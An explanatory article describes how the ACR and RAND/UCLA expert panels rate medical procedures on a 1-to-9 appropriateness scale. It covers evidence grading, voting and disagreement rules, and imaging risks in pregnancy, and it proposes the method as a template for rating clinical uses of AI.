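# Rating the Safety of AI Uses from 1 to 9: Medical Appropriateness Criteria as a Template

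## What is an appropriateness rating, and why apply it to uses of AI?

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional society, publishes ratings from 1 to 9 of how well a given scan suits a given clinical situation. For example, *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* rates CT angiography for a pregnant patient whose doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. CT angiography uses X-rays and an injected dye to produce cross-sectional images of the arteries. Of the 18 panellists who rated the scan, one gave it a 1, one a 2, three a 6, three a 7, six an 8 and four a 9. The median, the middle rating when all are put in order, is 8, so the ACR lists the scan as "usually appropriate" for this patient.

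The same panel rated the same scan for other patients. For a patient with a low or intermediate probability of a clot and a negative D-dimer (a blood test for the fragments that dissolving clots leave behind), the scan gets a 2, and no panellist rated it above 3. If the D-dimer is positive, the rating is 9, the score chosen by 14 of the 18 panellists. The scanner, the dye and the radiation dose range that the ACR prints beside the rating (1 to 10 millisieverts for an adult) are the same in all three cases. The patients differ, and so does the chance that the scan will reveal something worth knowing. Each rating therefore applies to a scan paired with a scenario, meaning the specific situation being rated. The ACR calls a scenario a "variant".

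### What the number means

The ACR took its definition of appropriateness from a method that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", without considering cost. Benefits include longer life, less pain and better functioning. Harms include death, illness, pain and time lost from work. Anxiety appears on both lists because a procedure can relieve or cause it.

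The word "expected" means that appropriateness is judged beforehand, so a scan that finds nothing may still have been appropriate. The margin excludes procedures whose benefits barely exceed their harms. Excluding cost is more a choice than a necessity. Most guidelines include cost, according to *Methodology for ESR iGuide content* (2019), which explains how the European Society of Radiology (ESR) adapts the American ratings. The ESR leaves cost out because its ratings have to apply across many different health systems. A rating of 8 therefore means that a scan is worth doing for the patient, whether or not the hospital should buy the scanner.

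Panellists express the balance of benefit and harm on the 1-to-9 scale, which falls into three bands:

| Rating | RAND/UCLA name | ACR name | Balance for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Usually not appropriate | Expected harms outweigh expected benefits |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | May be appropriate | About equal, or unclear |
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Usually appropriate | Expected benefits outweigh expected harms |

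The American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Rating Process* (2021) explains that the new names use "usually" because the doctor ordering the scan may know something about the patient that the scenario omits, and may decide differently as a result.

The middle band is harder to interpret than the other two. In the RAND/UCLA manual, a 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater cannot make the judgement. The ACR also puts a scan in this band when the evidence is contradictory, when subgroups within the scenario would need different ratings, or when the panellists' ratings are too far apart. The European version adds scans that are acceptable as a second choice when a better one exists. "May be appropriate" can therefore mean that benefits and harms are known to be balanced or that too little is known to judge, so reading it as mild approval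 will sometimes be wrong. A panel rating uses of AI would probably put many of them in this band because evidence is lacking.

The scale is also ordinal, which means that its numbers show order, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. A median suits such a scale because an average would treat the steps as equal. In the pregnant patient's case, the average of the 18 ratings is 7.0, one point below the median, mostly because two panellists answered 1 and 2.

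### Why Robert Brook and colleagues built the method

Robert Brook, a physician and health-policy researcher at RAND, worried that as medical care grew more complex, some patients were not getting procedures they needed while others were getting ones they didn't. In the mid-1980s, he and colleagues at RAND and UCLA built the method to measure both problems.

Counting unnecessary operations requires a standard for who should have had the operation. Randomised trials were the obvious source, but many procedures had none. Where trials did exist, their results were too coarse, because they described broad groups, while a doctor has to decide about a patient with particular symptoms, history and test results. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a patient considered for heart surgery who has severe chest pain despite the best available medication, disease in two coronary arteries that spares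 the upper part of one major vessel, moderately reduced pumping function, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. A difference in any one of these may change the right decision.

The number of such cases grows quickly with each characteristic considered. A Spanish panel in 1996 sorted heart patients by six patterns of arterial disease, two classes of chest pain, three levels of pumping function, three stress-test results, two levels of medication and two of surgical risk. These combine into 432 kinds of patient for a single presenting symptom. No programme of trials could test them all separately, yet doctors were already treating these people. Brook's group therefore gave experts a review of the available evidence and asked them to use their judgement to extend it to cases that trials had not covered. The experts rate each scenario privately, discuss the results and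 rate again.

RAND's early studies applied the finished ratings to the records of past patients. The researchers hypothesized that regions where doctors performed a procedure very often would have a larger share of inappropriate cases. In 1987, Mark Chassin and colleagues found that this was generally not so, which suggested that overuse and underuse could exist in the same place. Brook cited a British study with a similar result when he testified to a US Senate committee in 1999. Doctors in the United Kingdom performed about a seventh as many cardiac procedures as American doctors, but the study still found both gross overuse and gross underuse, so performing fewer procedures did not mean that doctors chose patients better.

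To address underuse, the RAND researchers added a stricter test called necessity. A procedure is necessary if it is appropriate, failing to offer it would be improper care, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the expected benefit is not small. A scan rated 8 for appropriateness is therefore reasonable for a doctor to order, but not necessarily required.

### What the ACR changed, and how far its criteria reach

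The ACR introduced its Appropriateness Criteria in 1993, keeping RAND's definition and scale. Most RAND-style studies rated one procedure for hundreds of kinds of patient, whereas an ACR panel takes one kind of patient and rates the scans a doctor might consider. For the pregnant patient with a suspected clot, the panel rated 14 options, from an ultrasound of the leg veins to a catheter threaded through the heart. It put four in the top band, ten in the bottom band and none in the middle.

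The American College of Radiology (ACR) also considers a different kind of benefit. A scan doesn't cure anything, so the ACR asks panellists to judge how well the information from it will move the patient towards the best outcome. This makes the ACR's version closer to the case of AI than the surgical original, because much of what AI systems produce is also information that someone else acts on.

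The latest count from the American College of Radiology (ACR) is 277 topics with more than 1,350 variants. (The ACR also counts 4,100 "clinical scenarios", which are more specific than variants.) Imaging Technology News' *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Add Topics, Increase Diagnostic Imaging Clinical Scenarios* (2017) gives totals of 178 topics and 890 variants for October 2017, so both have grown by about half. The European Society of Radiology has adapted the ratings since 2014, and its experts moved a scan to a different band in fewer than 10% of cases in their first two editions. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the European reviewers started from the American ratings and had to justify any changes.

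### Models and uses

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in medical and biological research*, an overview of the chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek in healthcare, lists applications that include suggesting diagnoses, writing post-operative instructions, preparing students for licensing examinations, remotely sorting patients by urgency, and checking citations. Since one model can do all of these, whether it is safe for medicine depends on the use, much as whether CT is appropriate depends on who is being scanned and why.

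Each rating would cover an AI use, meaning an AI system applied to a stated task, by stated users, on stated people, with stated safeguards. Suppose a hospital nurse has a chatbot draft discharge instructions in the patient's own language, and a qualified translator checks the draft before the patient sees it. Now suppose the same chatbot tells a person alone at home whether chest pain can wait until morning. The two uses would presumably get different ratings, even though the model is the same. The Coalition for Health AI, which writes guidance for developers and hospitals, draws a similar boundary. Bioethics Today's *Bridging the Gap* reports that the coalition's definition of the "system" includes the model, its interface, the clinical workflow and the environment around them.

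The RAND/UCLA manual's test for whether a scenario is detailed enough to rate also applies to uses of AI. A scenario should be homogeneous, meaning that one answer applies equally well to everyone in it. "Patients asking a chatbot about symptoms" fails badly because it covers both a mild rash and a possible heart attack. But the list of scenarios should also cover most of the people who might turn up and be short enough for panellists to finish, which in practice means no more than about 2,000 scenarios. Dividing AI uses finely enough to be homogeneous could quickly produce more than that.

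A rating also needs an alternative to compare the use with. The Spanish heart panel compared surgery and other ways of reopening the arteries with continued medication. A chatbot that assesses chest pain might rate poorly against a nurse on a telephone line but well against no advice, so the scenario would have to say which alternative the person has.

### Why the template is attractive for AI

The situation with AI in medicine today looks much like the one Brook's group faced, in that use has outpaced evidence. According to *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, 66% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI tools regularly, while peer-reviewed research is unlikely to keep up with the pace of development. Studies comparing the advice of general-purpose models with clinical guidelines have found moderate to high agreement in cancer care and more mixed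 results elsewhere. By the time such a study is published, doctors may be using a newer model.

An expert panel is most wanted where evidence is thin, which is also where its answers are least reliable. *The management of heart failure cardiogenic shock*, an international panel's report on a form of heart failure, recommends the method particularly for areas where practice is uncertain or research is lacking. Fitch and colleagues are more cautious, describing the method as a way of extrapolating from a base of evidence and expecting panels to be less reliable where that base is weak. A rating for an AI use would therefore need a separate label for the strength of the evidence behind it, as the ACR's ratings already have.

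Organizations already have to decide which uses of AI to allow. The American Medical Association advises health systems to set rules for permitted and prohibited uses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, and laws and company policies already sort AI uses into their own classes. CPSA, the medical regulator in the Canadian province of Alberta, comes closest to RAND's definition. Its *When is it appropriate (or inappropriate) to use AI in patient care?* (2026) instructs physicians to use AI only if it supports or improves the quality of care, and to consider the harms of not using it as well as the harms of using it. This covers both overuse and underuse, but it leaves each physician to weigh the benefits and harms alone, with no list of scenarios or panel to consult.

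### An untried template

No one appears to have published a proposal to rate AI uses by the full RAND/UCLA method, or to have tried using the method this way. There is no established literature comparing scan ratings with AI policy.

Even the American College of Radiology (ACR), which already has a method for rating appropriateness, governs AI by other means. Its *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* sets out principles and management practices for people who use AI on medical images. In December 2026 the ACR also began accrediting radiology facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Accreditation applies to a facility and does not give a radiologist a numerical rating for a particular use of AI on a particular kind of patient.

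Several research teams have borrowed parts of the RAND/UCLA method, generally to grade what an AI system recommends. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of the safety of medical AI, physicians rated possible clinical actions on a 9-point scale derived partly from the method. If they rated ordering a certain blood test as appropriate, for example, a model would get credit for recommending it. The physicians did not rate whether a patient should consult the model in the first place. For *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), 20 experts used the method's independent judgement and structured feedback to write scoring rules for 40 cancer cases, but did not adopt its panel size, number of rounds or thresholds for disagreement. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses a four-point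 scale of clinical appropriateness, which a language model applies to answers from physicians and from other models.

The method can be used for more than medical procedures. In *Organizing healthcare delivery in the era of disease-modifying therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease*, an Italian panel used it to rate 55 statements about how to organise care, which are more like rules about AI than a scan is. Every statement received a median of 8 or 9. All 55 may have been good ideas, but the ratings cannot help anyone choose between options when every rating is near the top of the scale. A panel on AI uses would learn more from scenarios that its members expect to disagree about.

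## How does an expert panel arrive at a number from 1 to 9?

An ACR rating begins with a literature search and usually ends with the median of the panellists' votes. The steps in between come from the RAND/UCLA method, though the ACR has shortened some of them.

### Collecting and grading the evidence

Researchers first review what is known about a procedure, so that every panellist works from the same evidence. Fitch and colleagues estimate that this takes at least six months of effort if no earlier review exists. The reviewers rank studies by design, with large randomised trials at the top and series of consecutive cases at the bottom, but they keep weaker studies where nothing better exists.

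Staff at the American College of Radiology (ACR) do much of this work. They search the literature, obtain the articles and draft a table of the evidence, according to the college's overview of the programme, *ACR Appropriateness Criteria®*. The table lists each study's type, size, aim, results and quality grade, from 1 (best) to 4.

The grade comes from counting. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Evidence Document* (2019) lists eight features that staff look for in a study of a diagnostic test:

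- The results come with a measure of uncertainty.
- The researchers designed the study before collecting the data.
- They recruited patients systematically, or took every eligible patient in turn.
- They named a reference standard to compare the test with.
- They applied that standard to all patients in the same way.
- At least two people read the results independently.
- The readers interpreted the test without knowing the reference result.
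- They interpreted the reference standard without knowing the test result.

A study with all eight features is rated 1, one with six or seven is rated 2, one with three to five is rated 3, and one with fewer is rated 4. An article with no statistical comparison of results is rated 4 regardless of its count. The count is easy to apply consistently, but it gives every feature the same weight. A study loses one point if its readers already knew the right answer and one point if it used old records, even if one of these flaws distorted the results more than the other.

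Panellists can challenge a grade that staff have assigned. If staff and the panel's leaders do not settle the matter, the grade changes only with the approval of two thirds of the panel.

### Writing the scenarios

While the review is under way, clinicians and methodologists write the scenarios. In a RAND-style study, these form a grid that combines the patient characteristics doctors consider. The practical maximum is five or six characteristics per chapter. Each patient must fit only one scenario.

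Whoever writes the grid also has to define its terms. For a European panel on endoscopy in 1998, an episode of dyspepsia (indigestion) had to last at least seven days, and a new episode could begin only after a month without symptoms or treatment. Without such definitions, two panellists might give different ratings because they had different patients in mind. Terms in AI scenarios would need defining too. If a scenario specified "human oversight" without defining it, one panellist might imagine a doctor reading every output and another a monthly audit.

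A Dutch team studying treatments for an enlarged prostate held a "round zero" meeting, where the panel discussed the patients, treatments and definitions before rating anything. The panelists then disagreed very little in the first round of ratings. The team had no comparison panel that skipped the meeting, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between experts is about wording.

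The ACR also has the panel rate only scans that doctors generally use for the condition, and it leaves out techniques that the US Food and Drug Administration classes as investigational. A scan's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean that the panel rated it low.

### Two rounds of rating

Panellists in a RAND-style study receive the evidence review, the scenarios and the definitions by post. Fitch and colleagues expect the review to take five to ten hours to read. A practised panellist can rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, so a list of 2,000 would take 10 to 13 hours. Panellists are instructed to use their own judgement, rather than guess what other experts would say, and to consider an average patient seeing an average physician in an average hospital. They rate alone and usually do not know who else is on the panel.

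The private first round comes from the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to forecast social and technological change. Experts answered the same questions several times and saw the group's answers between rounds. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) explains that this process draws on the knowledge of several people while limiting groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities.

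The RAND/UCLA method is a modified Delphi because its panellists meet for a day or two between rounds, whereas the original Delphi panellists never met. Each panellist gets a form showing how many colleagues chose each number, with their own earlier rating marked. After discussing each group of scenarios, everyone rates all of them again, including those on which the panel already agreed.

The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from misunderstanding. Suppose half the panel rates a heart procedure highly for "mild angina" and half rates it poorly. Cardiologists and surgeons may view the procedure differently, in which case the disagreement should remain. But "mild angina" covers two classes of chest pain, and the panellists may have pictured different ones. If so, the moderator can split the scenario by class and ask for separate ratings.

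The moderator also looks for patterns that make little clinical sense. For example, if a panel rates surgery as appropriate for patients with moderately reduced heart function but uncertain for those with better or worse function, somebody should be able to explain why.

Panellists do not have to agree at the end. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, where panel members stayed secluded until they agreed on a statement. The result was often the "lowest common denominator". RAND panellists' ratings usually move closer together in the second round, but the method measures how far apart they remain.

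The ACR follows a shorter route, which the American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Rating Round Information* (2021) sets out:

1. Panellists rate each scan anonymously.
2. If the ratings show no disagreement, their median decides the recommendation.
3. If they do show disagreement, the panel holds a conference call to check that the scenario is clear and that everyone is considering the evidence.
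4. The panellists rate again some time after the call.
5. If they still disagree, the ACR assigns a 5 and the category "may be appropriate".

Holding a call only after disagreement must save a lot of time in a programme with more than a thousand variants. But if all the panellists misread a scenario in the same way, they would agree and no call would take place. A RAND moderator would have a better chance of catching the mistake.

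The last step also discards information. RAND puts a disputed scenario in the uncertain category "whatever the median", but leaves the median unchanged. The ACR replaces the number with a 5, so a scan that most panellists rated poorly can get the same published rating as one that most thought evenly balanced.

### The median and the tie rule

On a panel of 18, the median is halfway between the ninth and tenth highest ratings, so it can fall between two categories.

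This happened when the ACR's panel considered patients with a high probability of pulmonary embolism before any imaging. One option was transthoracic echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart through the chest wall. The American College of Radiology's appendix gives these votes:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

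The ninth rating is a 3 and the tenth is a 4, so the median is 3.5. The ACR published a 4, which puts the scan in the "may be appropriate" category. If one of the three panellists who chose 4 had chosen 3, the median would have been 3 and the scan would have been rated "usually not appropriate".

Fitch and colleagues describe two ways to settle such ties. The more common one moves the scenario into the higher category, so that 3.5 counts as uncertain and 6.5 as appropriate. They acknowledge that this rule is biased towards finding procedures appropriate and "favours physician autonomy". The alternative puts both 3.5 and 6.5 in the middle category. The echocardiogram falls in the middle category under either rule, and would have stayed in the lowest only if its score had been rounded down.

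The ACR seems to round all halves up. Seven of the 38 ratings in its three non-pregnant scenarios have a median ending in .5, and each was published as the next whole number. Rounding changed the category only for the echocardiogram. In ratings of AI uses, the same rule would favor whoever wanted to use the system in close cases. A panel that thought the burden of proof should fall on them could round down instead.

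A median also does not show why panellists chose their ratings. For the same high-probability patients, 11 of the 18 panellists gave a 5 to magnetic resonance angiography with contrast, which images the arteries without X-rays. The tally does not show how many of those 11 felt unable to judge.

Some recent panels have tried to separate such answers from the rest. In *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, panellists could answer "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out of the median. The panel in *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management of burn inhalation injury* included plastic surgeons who reported limited expertise in managing airways and ventilators. For those topics, the researchers also analysed the ratings of the ten anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors separately. A panel on AI would probably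 need one of these methods, since few people know both the clinical task and the system well.

### When do ratings count as disagreement?

RAND's researchers tried several definitions of disagreement. One of the earliest counted a scenario as disputed if at least one panellist chose 1 and at least one chose 9. By that test, the ACR's panel disagreed about CT angiography for patients with a high probability of a clot, even though 16 of its 18 members chose 9, one chose 8 and only one chose 1.

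The researchers settled on what is now called the classic rule, for a panel of nine:

- **Disagreement:** at least three panellists rate the scenario from 1 to 3, and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.
- **Agreement:** no more than two panellists give a rating outside the three-point band (1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9) that contains the median.

Ratings that meet neither definition are indeterminate. Only disagreement affects the category, so studies rarely use the definition of agreement.

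Larger panels need higher thresholds. For disagreement, a group of European panels kept the minimum of three ratings at each end of the scale for panels of 8 to 10 members, but raised it to four for panels of 11 to 13 and five for panels of 14 to 16. Agreement allowed up to three ratings outside the median's band in panels of 11 to 13, and up to four in panels of 14 to 16. Within each size range, larger panels reach disagreement more easily because the same minimum is a smaller share of the panel. Three people make up 38% of a panel of eight but only 30% of a panel of ten.

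RAND also restated the classic rule as a pair of binomial tests, which treat the panel as a random sample from a large population of similar experts. The test for disagreement uses two hypotheses: that 90% of that population would rate the scenario from 1 to 6, and that 90% would rate it from 4 to 9. The panel disagrees if its ratings are improbable under both hypotheses at the 0.10 level.

With nine panellists, this test reproduces the classic rule. If only 10% of the population would give a rating from 7 to 9, the chance that three or more of nine panellists would do so is about 5%, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis. The chance that two or more would is about 23%, which is too high to reject it. The same calculation applies at the bottom of the scale, so disagreement again takes three ratings at each end, or four at each end for a panel of 18.

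The test for agreement starts from the hypothesis that 80% of the population would choose the band containing the panel's median. The panel counts as agreeing unless the test rejects this hypothesis at the 0.33 level. For nine panellists, this again allows up to two ratings outside the band.

All these rules count ratings at the ends of the scale, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 can matter more than it should. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a measure based on the spread of the ratings. They called it the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry, or IPRAS. It works as follows:

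1. Put the ratings in order and find the 30th and 70th percentiles.
2. Subtract the lower from the higher to get the interpercentile range (IPR).
3. Find the midpoint of that range and its distance from 5, the centre of the scale.
4. Calculate the threshold: IPRAS = 2.35 + (1.5 × that distance).
5. If the IPR is larger than the IPRAS, the panel disagrees.

The threshold is higher when the ratings lie towards one end of the scale, because a spread around 2 may separate only firm opponents of a procedure from mild ones, whereas the same spread around 5 separates opponents from supporters.

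Fitch and colleagues give the example of 12 panellists, of whom six rated a scenario from 1 to 3, four rated it 6, and two rated it in the top band, 7 to 9. The 30th percentile is 2.3 and the 70th is 6.0, so the IPR is 3.7. The midpoint of these percentiles, 4.15, is 0.85 from the centre of the scale, so the threshold is 2.35 + (1.5 × 0.85), or about 3.63. The IPR exceeds the threshold, so the panel is classed as disagreeing. The classic approach would not have found disagreement, even though half the panel rated the scenario 3 or lower and half rated it 6 or higher, because it needs four ratings in the top band for a panel of this size.

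In their second example, eight of the 12 panellists rated the scenario from 1 to 3 and four rated it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the classic approach but not under the new measure, because the IPR of 3.5 is below the threshold of about 3.78. Fitch and colleagues prefer the new measure's result because two thirds of the panel gave low ratings. That preference is debatable, since a third of the experts thought the procedure appropriate, and someone deciding whether to allow a risky use of AI might well want to know about that split.

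In an initial test on 5,566 scenarios, the two approaches differed on 96. Of these, 75 showed disagreement only under the new measure and 21 only under the classic rule. The results matched so closely partly because the researchers chose the values 2.35 and 1.5 to reproduce the classic results.

### Ratings that the ACR's formula does not explain

The American College of Radiology's 2021 account of its rating process gives no formula for disagreement among panelists, but in its evidence document the College states that it uses the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS). Two of the pulmonary embolism ratings do not fit this method.

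One is for an ultrasound scan of the leg veins, where clots often form before travelling to the lungs. For patients with a high probability of pulmonary embolism, 12 of the 18 panellists rated the scan from 1 to 3, and the other six rated it from 4 to 6. The median is 2, but the ACR reports disagreement, publishes a rating of 5, and also lists 5 in the column headed "median".

The other is for a "triple rule-out" CT scan, which checks the lung arteries, the aorta and the heart's own arteries together. For patients with a low or intermediate probability of a clot and a positive D-dimer, its median is 3, but the ACR again reports disagreement and a rating of 5. The table compares these two ratings with two from the same appendix that the ACR did not mark as disputed:

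| Scan and scenario | Votes for 1 to 9 | Median | IPR | IPRAS threshold | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg ultrasound, high probability | 4, 6, 2, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 5.43 | 5, disagreement |
| Triple rule-out CT, positive D-dimer | 1, 6, 3, 2, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 4.68 | 5, disagreement |
| Triple rule-out CT, high probability | 2, 6, 3, 2, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 5.35 | 3 |
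| Transthoracic echocardiography, high probability | 5, 3, 1, 3, 4, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.68 | 4 |

None of the four comes close to its threshold. The classic rule and the binomial test would not find disagreement either, because no scan here has more than one rating from 7 to 9. Adjusting the constants in the formula would not help, because the second and fourth rows have the same percentiles, 2.0 and 4.9, and any rule based on those percentiles would treat them alike.

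The appendix does not explain the discrepancy. The printed votes and the finding of disagreement may come from different rounds, or someone may have made a clerical error. Fitch and colleagues strongly recommend entering every rating twice, in separate databases, to catch such errors. On the printed votes, both disputed scans would have been "usually not appropriate", but the ACR lists them as "may be appropriate".

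Readers can find this discrepancy only because the ACR publishes its tallies. If a panel rated AI uses and published only a category for each, nobody outside the panel could check whether the category followed from the votes.

### Why the strength of evidence has a separate label

Apart from the rating, the ACR labels the amount and quality of the research behind it:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
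| Strong | Good studies of the same or a very similar situation, with similar results |
| Moderate | Good studies, but their results may differ or they may fit the situation less closely |
| Limited | Only poor-quality studies or reviews |
| Expert consensus | No relevant literature, but no disagreement in the panel |
| Expert opinion | The panel disagreed |

Two scans with the same rating can differ greatly in the evidence behind them. For patients with a positive D-dimer, transthoracic echocardiography and an ordinary chest CT with contrast are both rated 2. The echocardiography rating is based on eight references and labeled "strong", while the CT rating has no references and is labeled "expert consensus". The panel advises against both scans, but a good new study would be more likely to change the CT rating.

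The labels depend partly on the number of studies. For patients with a negative D-dimer, the evidence on chest CT without contrast is labeled "limited". The evidence on pulmonary arteriography, in which a doctor threads a catheter to the arteries of the lung, is labeled "strong". It includes the same six references plus three more, none with a quality grade better than 3. Under the ACR's rules, one good study is enough if at least three weaker ones support it, and the extra references seem to have been enough to meet this requirement.

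Evidence and voting are also not fully separate. The evidence does not enter the calculation of disagreement, but disagreement overrides the evidence label. Triple rule-out CT has the same four references in two scenarios, but its label is "strong" where the panel agreed and "expert opinion" where the ACR reports disagreement. The label for leg ultrasound likewise changes from "moderate" to "expert opinion" with the same five references, two of which have the top quality grade. Someone who saw only "expert opinion" might conclude that no good studies existed. A scheme for AI uses could avoid this by reporting the evidence and the disagreement separately.

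### Why panellists ignore cost

The RAND/UCLA method leaves out cost because it treats effectiveness as the first question and affordability as a later one. Physicians can judge whether a procedure does more good than harm. Fitch and colleagues argue that patients, consumers and those who pay for care should then join the discussion about whether to provide it.

Panellists don't always find it easy to ignore cost, and moderators may have to remind them, especially when they are rating a procedure for screening the general population. The definition has also changed, since the version that Coulter and colleagues quote lists cost among the risks, next to pain and discomfort. Leaving cost out may matter less in practice than one would expect, because Fitch and colleagues cite two studies in which physicians' ratings agreed rather well with cost-effectiveness models.

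Leaving out cost could matter more for AI, because low cost is often a large part of the case for using it. Under the RAND/UCLA definition, a chatbot's lower price could not offset advice that was less safe than a nurse's. A hospital might still choose the chatbot to save money, but it would have to defend that choice separately from the rating.

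## What do the ratings say about imaging in pregnancy?

A scan during pregnancy can harm or benefit both the woman and the fetus. The fetus can absorb radiation or contrast agent from a scan that doctors ordered for the woman, but it can also die if they miss what is wrong with her. Each panellist still gives the scan a single number from 1 to 9. The ACR defines its categories by the risk-benefit ratio "for patients" and gives no rule for weighing the woman's interests against the fetus's, so panellists must decide that themselves.

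The American College of Radiology (ACR) sets out the radiation risks in a separate document, the *Practice Parameter for Imaging Pregnant or Potentially Pregnant Patients with Ionizing Radiation*, which it wrote with the Society for Pediatric Radiology and last revised in 2023. The document covers X-rays, CT and nuclear medicine, in which the patient receives a radioactive tracer. Other ACR manuals cover MRI and contrast agents.

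### How much radiation reaches the fetus

The radiation dose is the energy deposited in each kilogram of tissue, measured in milligrays (mGy). The dose to the fetus depends mostly on whether it lies in the beam. In a CT scan of the head or chest, only a very small amount of radiation reaches the fetus, by scattering inside the mother's body. A CT scan that passes once over the abdomen and pelvis typically gives the fetus 10 to 25 mGy, and less than 35 mGy if staff manage the scan well. Most ordinary X-ray images and nuclear medicine scans give it well under 20 mGy.

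Doses above 100 mGy are rare. They can occur when a doctor uses fluoroscopy, which is continuous X-ray imaging, to guide instruments through the pelvis, partly because nobody can predict how long that will take.

Technologists used to wrap a pregnant patient's pelvis in a shield during scans of other parts of the body, mainly to reassure her. The American College of Radiology now recommends against this. Most of the fetal exposure in such a scan comes from radiation that scatters inside the body, and a shield can increase the amount that reaches the uterus.

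### Which doses cause harm

Radiation can harm a fetus in two ways. Deterministic effects, such as malformations, occur only above a threshold dose and become more severe as the dose rises. Stochastic effects, mainly cancer, may occur at any dose, and a higher dose makes them more likely but not necessarily worse.

The ACR lists no deterministic effects below 50 mGy at any stage of pregnancy. Above that, the stage matters:

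| Weeks after conception | 50 to 100 mGy | More than 100 mGy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Probably none | Possible miscarriage |
| 3 to 8 | Uncertain, probably too subtle to detect | Possible malformations, more likely at higher doses |
| 9 to 15 | Uncertain, probably too subtle to detect | Risk of lower IQ or intellectual disability, rising with dose |
| 16 to 25 | None | No detectable loss of IQ at diagnostic doses |
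| After 25 | None | None at diagnostic doses |

The fetal brain is most vulnerable to radiation between weeks 9 and 15, when its nerve cells are dividing and moving into place. Much of the evidence comes from people who were in the womb when the atomic bombs fell on Japan. Few of them received doses close to the threshold for severe intellectual disability, so estimates of that threshold run from 60 to 310 mGy. The lowest dose with a documented case is 610 mGy, about 24 times the 25 mGy that a fetus might get from an abdominal CT scan. The American College of Radiology therefore advises that a dose below 100 mGy is no reason to end a pregnancy.

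An increased risk of cancer is harder to rule out. The ACR projects that a fetal dose of 20 mGy would cause at most 40 extra cancers over the lifetimes of 5,000 babies, an increase of 0.8 percentage points, and that 50 mGy would add roughly 2 percentage points. At the same rate, a typical abdominal CT scan would add between 0.4 and 1 percentage point. About 42% of people develop cancer from other causes.

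These projections assume that risk falls in a straight line from high doses, where researchers have measured it, to low doses, where they have not. Clark, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quality and Safety in Medical Imaging During Pregnancy and Lactation* that radiologists use this model because it is the most cautious, even if it is not the most likely to be right. Two French academies reject it for doses below 100 mGy. Nobody has directly measured the cancer risk to a fetus from a CT scan.

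Experts also disagree about how the risk depends on the timing of exposure. A British survey of childhood cancer found that exposure in the first trimester roughly tripled the risk, while later exposure raised it by about 30%. The ACR's practice parameter treats the risk as fairly constant once the organs start to form.

The ACR is somewhat inconsistent about whether to publish such numbers. *Radiation Dose Assessment Introduction*, by its radiation subcommittee (Johnson, Burton and colleagues, 2023), quotes a warning from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine that predictions of cancer from diagnostic imaging are "highly speculative" and may frighten patients into refusing scans they need. But the practice parameter includes such predictions, with the caveat that nobody can be more precise.

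### The uncertainty about gadolinium

Many scans use an injected contrast agent to make blood vessels or inflamed tissue stand out. The agents for CT contain iodine, and the main concern in pregnancy is that the iodine could give the baby an underactive thyroid. Clark and colleagues know of no documented case of this after a pregnant woman was injected with a modern agent, and they advise doctors not to withhold it from a patient who needs it.

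MRI contrast agents contain gadolinium, a metal that may harm the fetus if its ions come loose from the rest of the agent. Studies of other primates show that at least some of these agents cross the placenta. The most worrying human evidence is a 2016 study of births in Ontario that included 397 women who had received gadolinium while pregnant. Stillbirth and death soon after birth were more common among their babies than in the comparison group, as were rheumatological, inflammatory and skin conditions, but birth defects were not. The researchers called the findings exploratory because some could be due to chance, and according to the ACR's contrast manual, questions about the study's methods remain open. Another study followed 26 women who received gadolinium in the first trimester and found no harm, but it was too small to reveal uncommon harms.

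The ACR's manual strongly discourages gadolinium in pregnancy unless the scan is essential and doctors cannot get the information without it. A physicist can estimate the fetal dose of radiation and look up its likely effects, but nobody can do the same for gadolinium.

### The risk of not scanning

The practice parameter also warns that an overly worried patient may forgo a scan she needs, which can endanger her and the fetus. Appendicitis is one example. The American College of Radiology's *Right Lower Quadrant Pain* (2022) reports that pregnant women with appendicitis are more likely than others to arrive with a perforated or gangrenous appendix, and that perforation raises the risk of losing the fetus.

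Operating without a good scan is risky too. Before one institution began using MRI for pregnant patients with suspected appendicitis, 17 of the 31 who had surgery there (55%) did not have the disease. Afterward, the figure was 15 of 51 (29%).

### Acute pelvic pain

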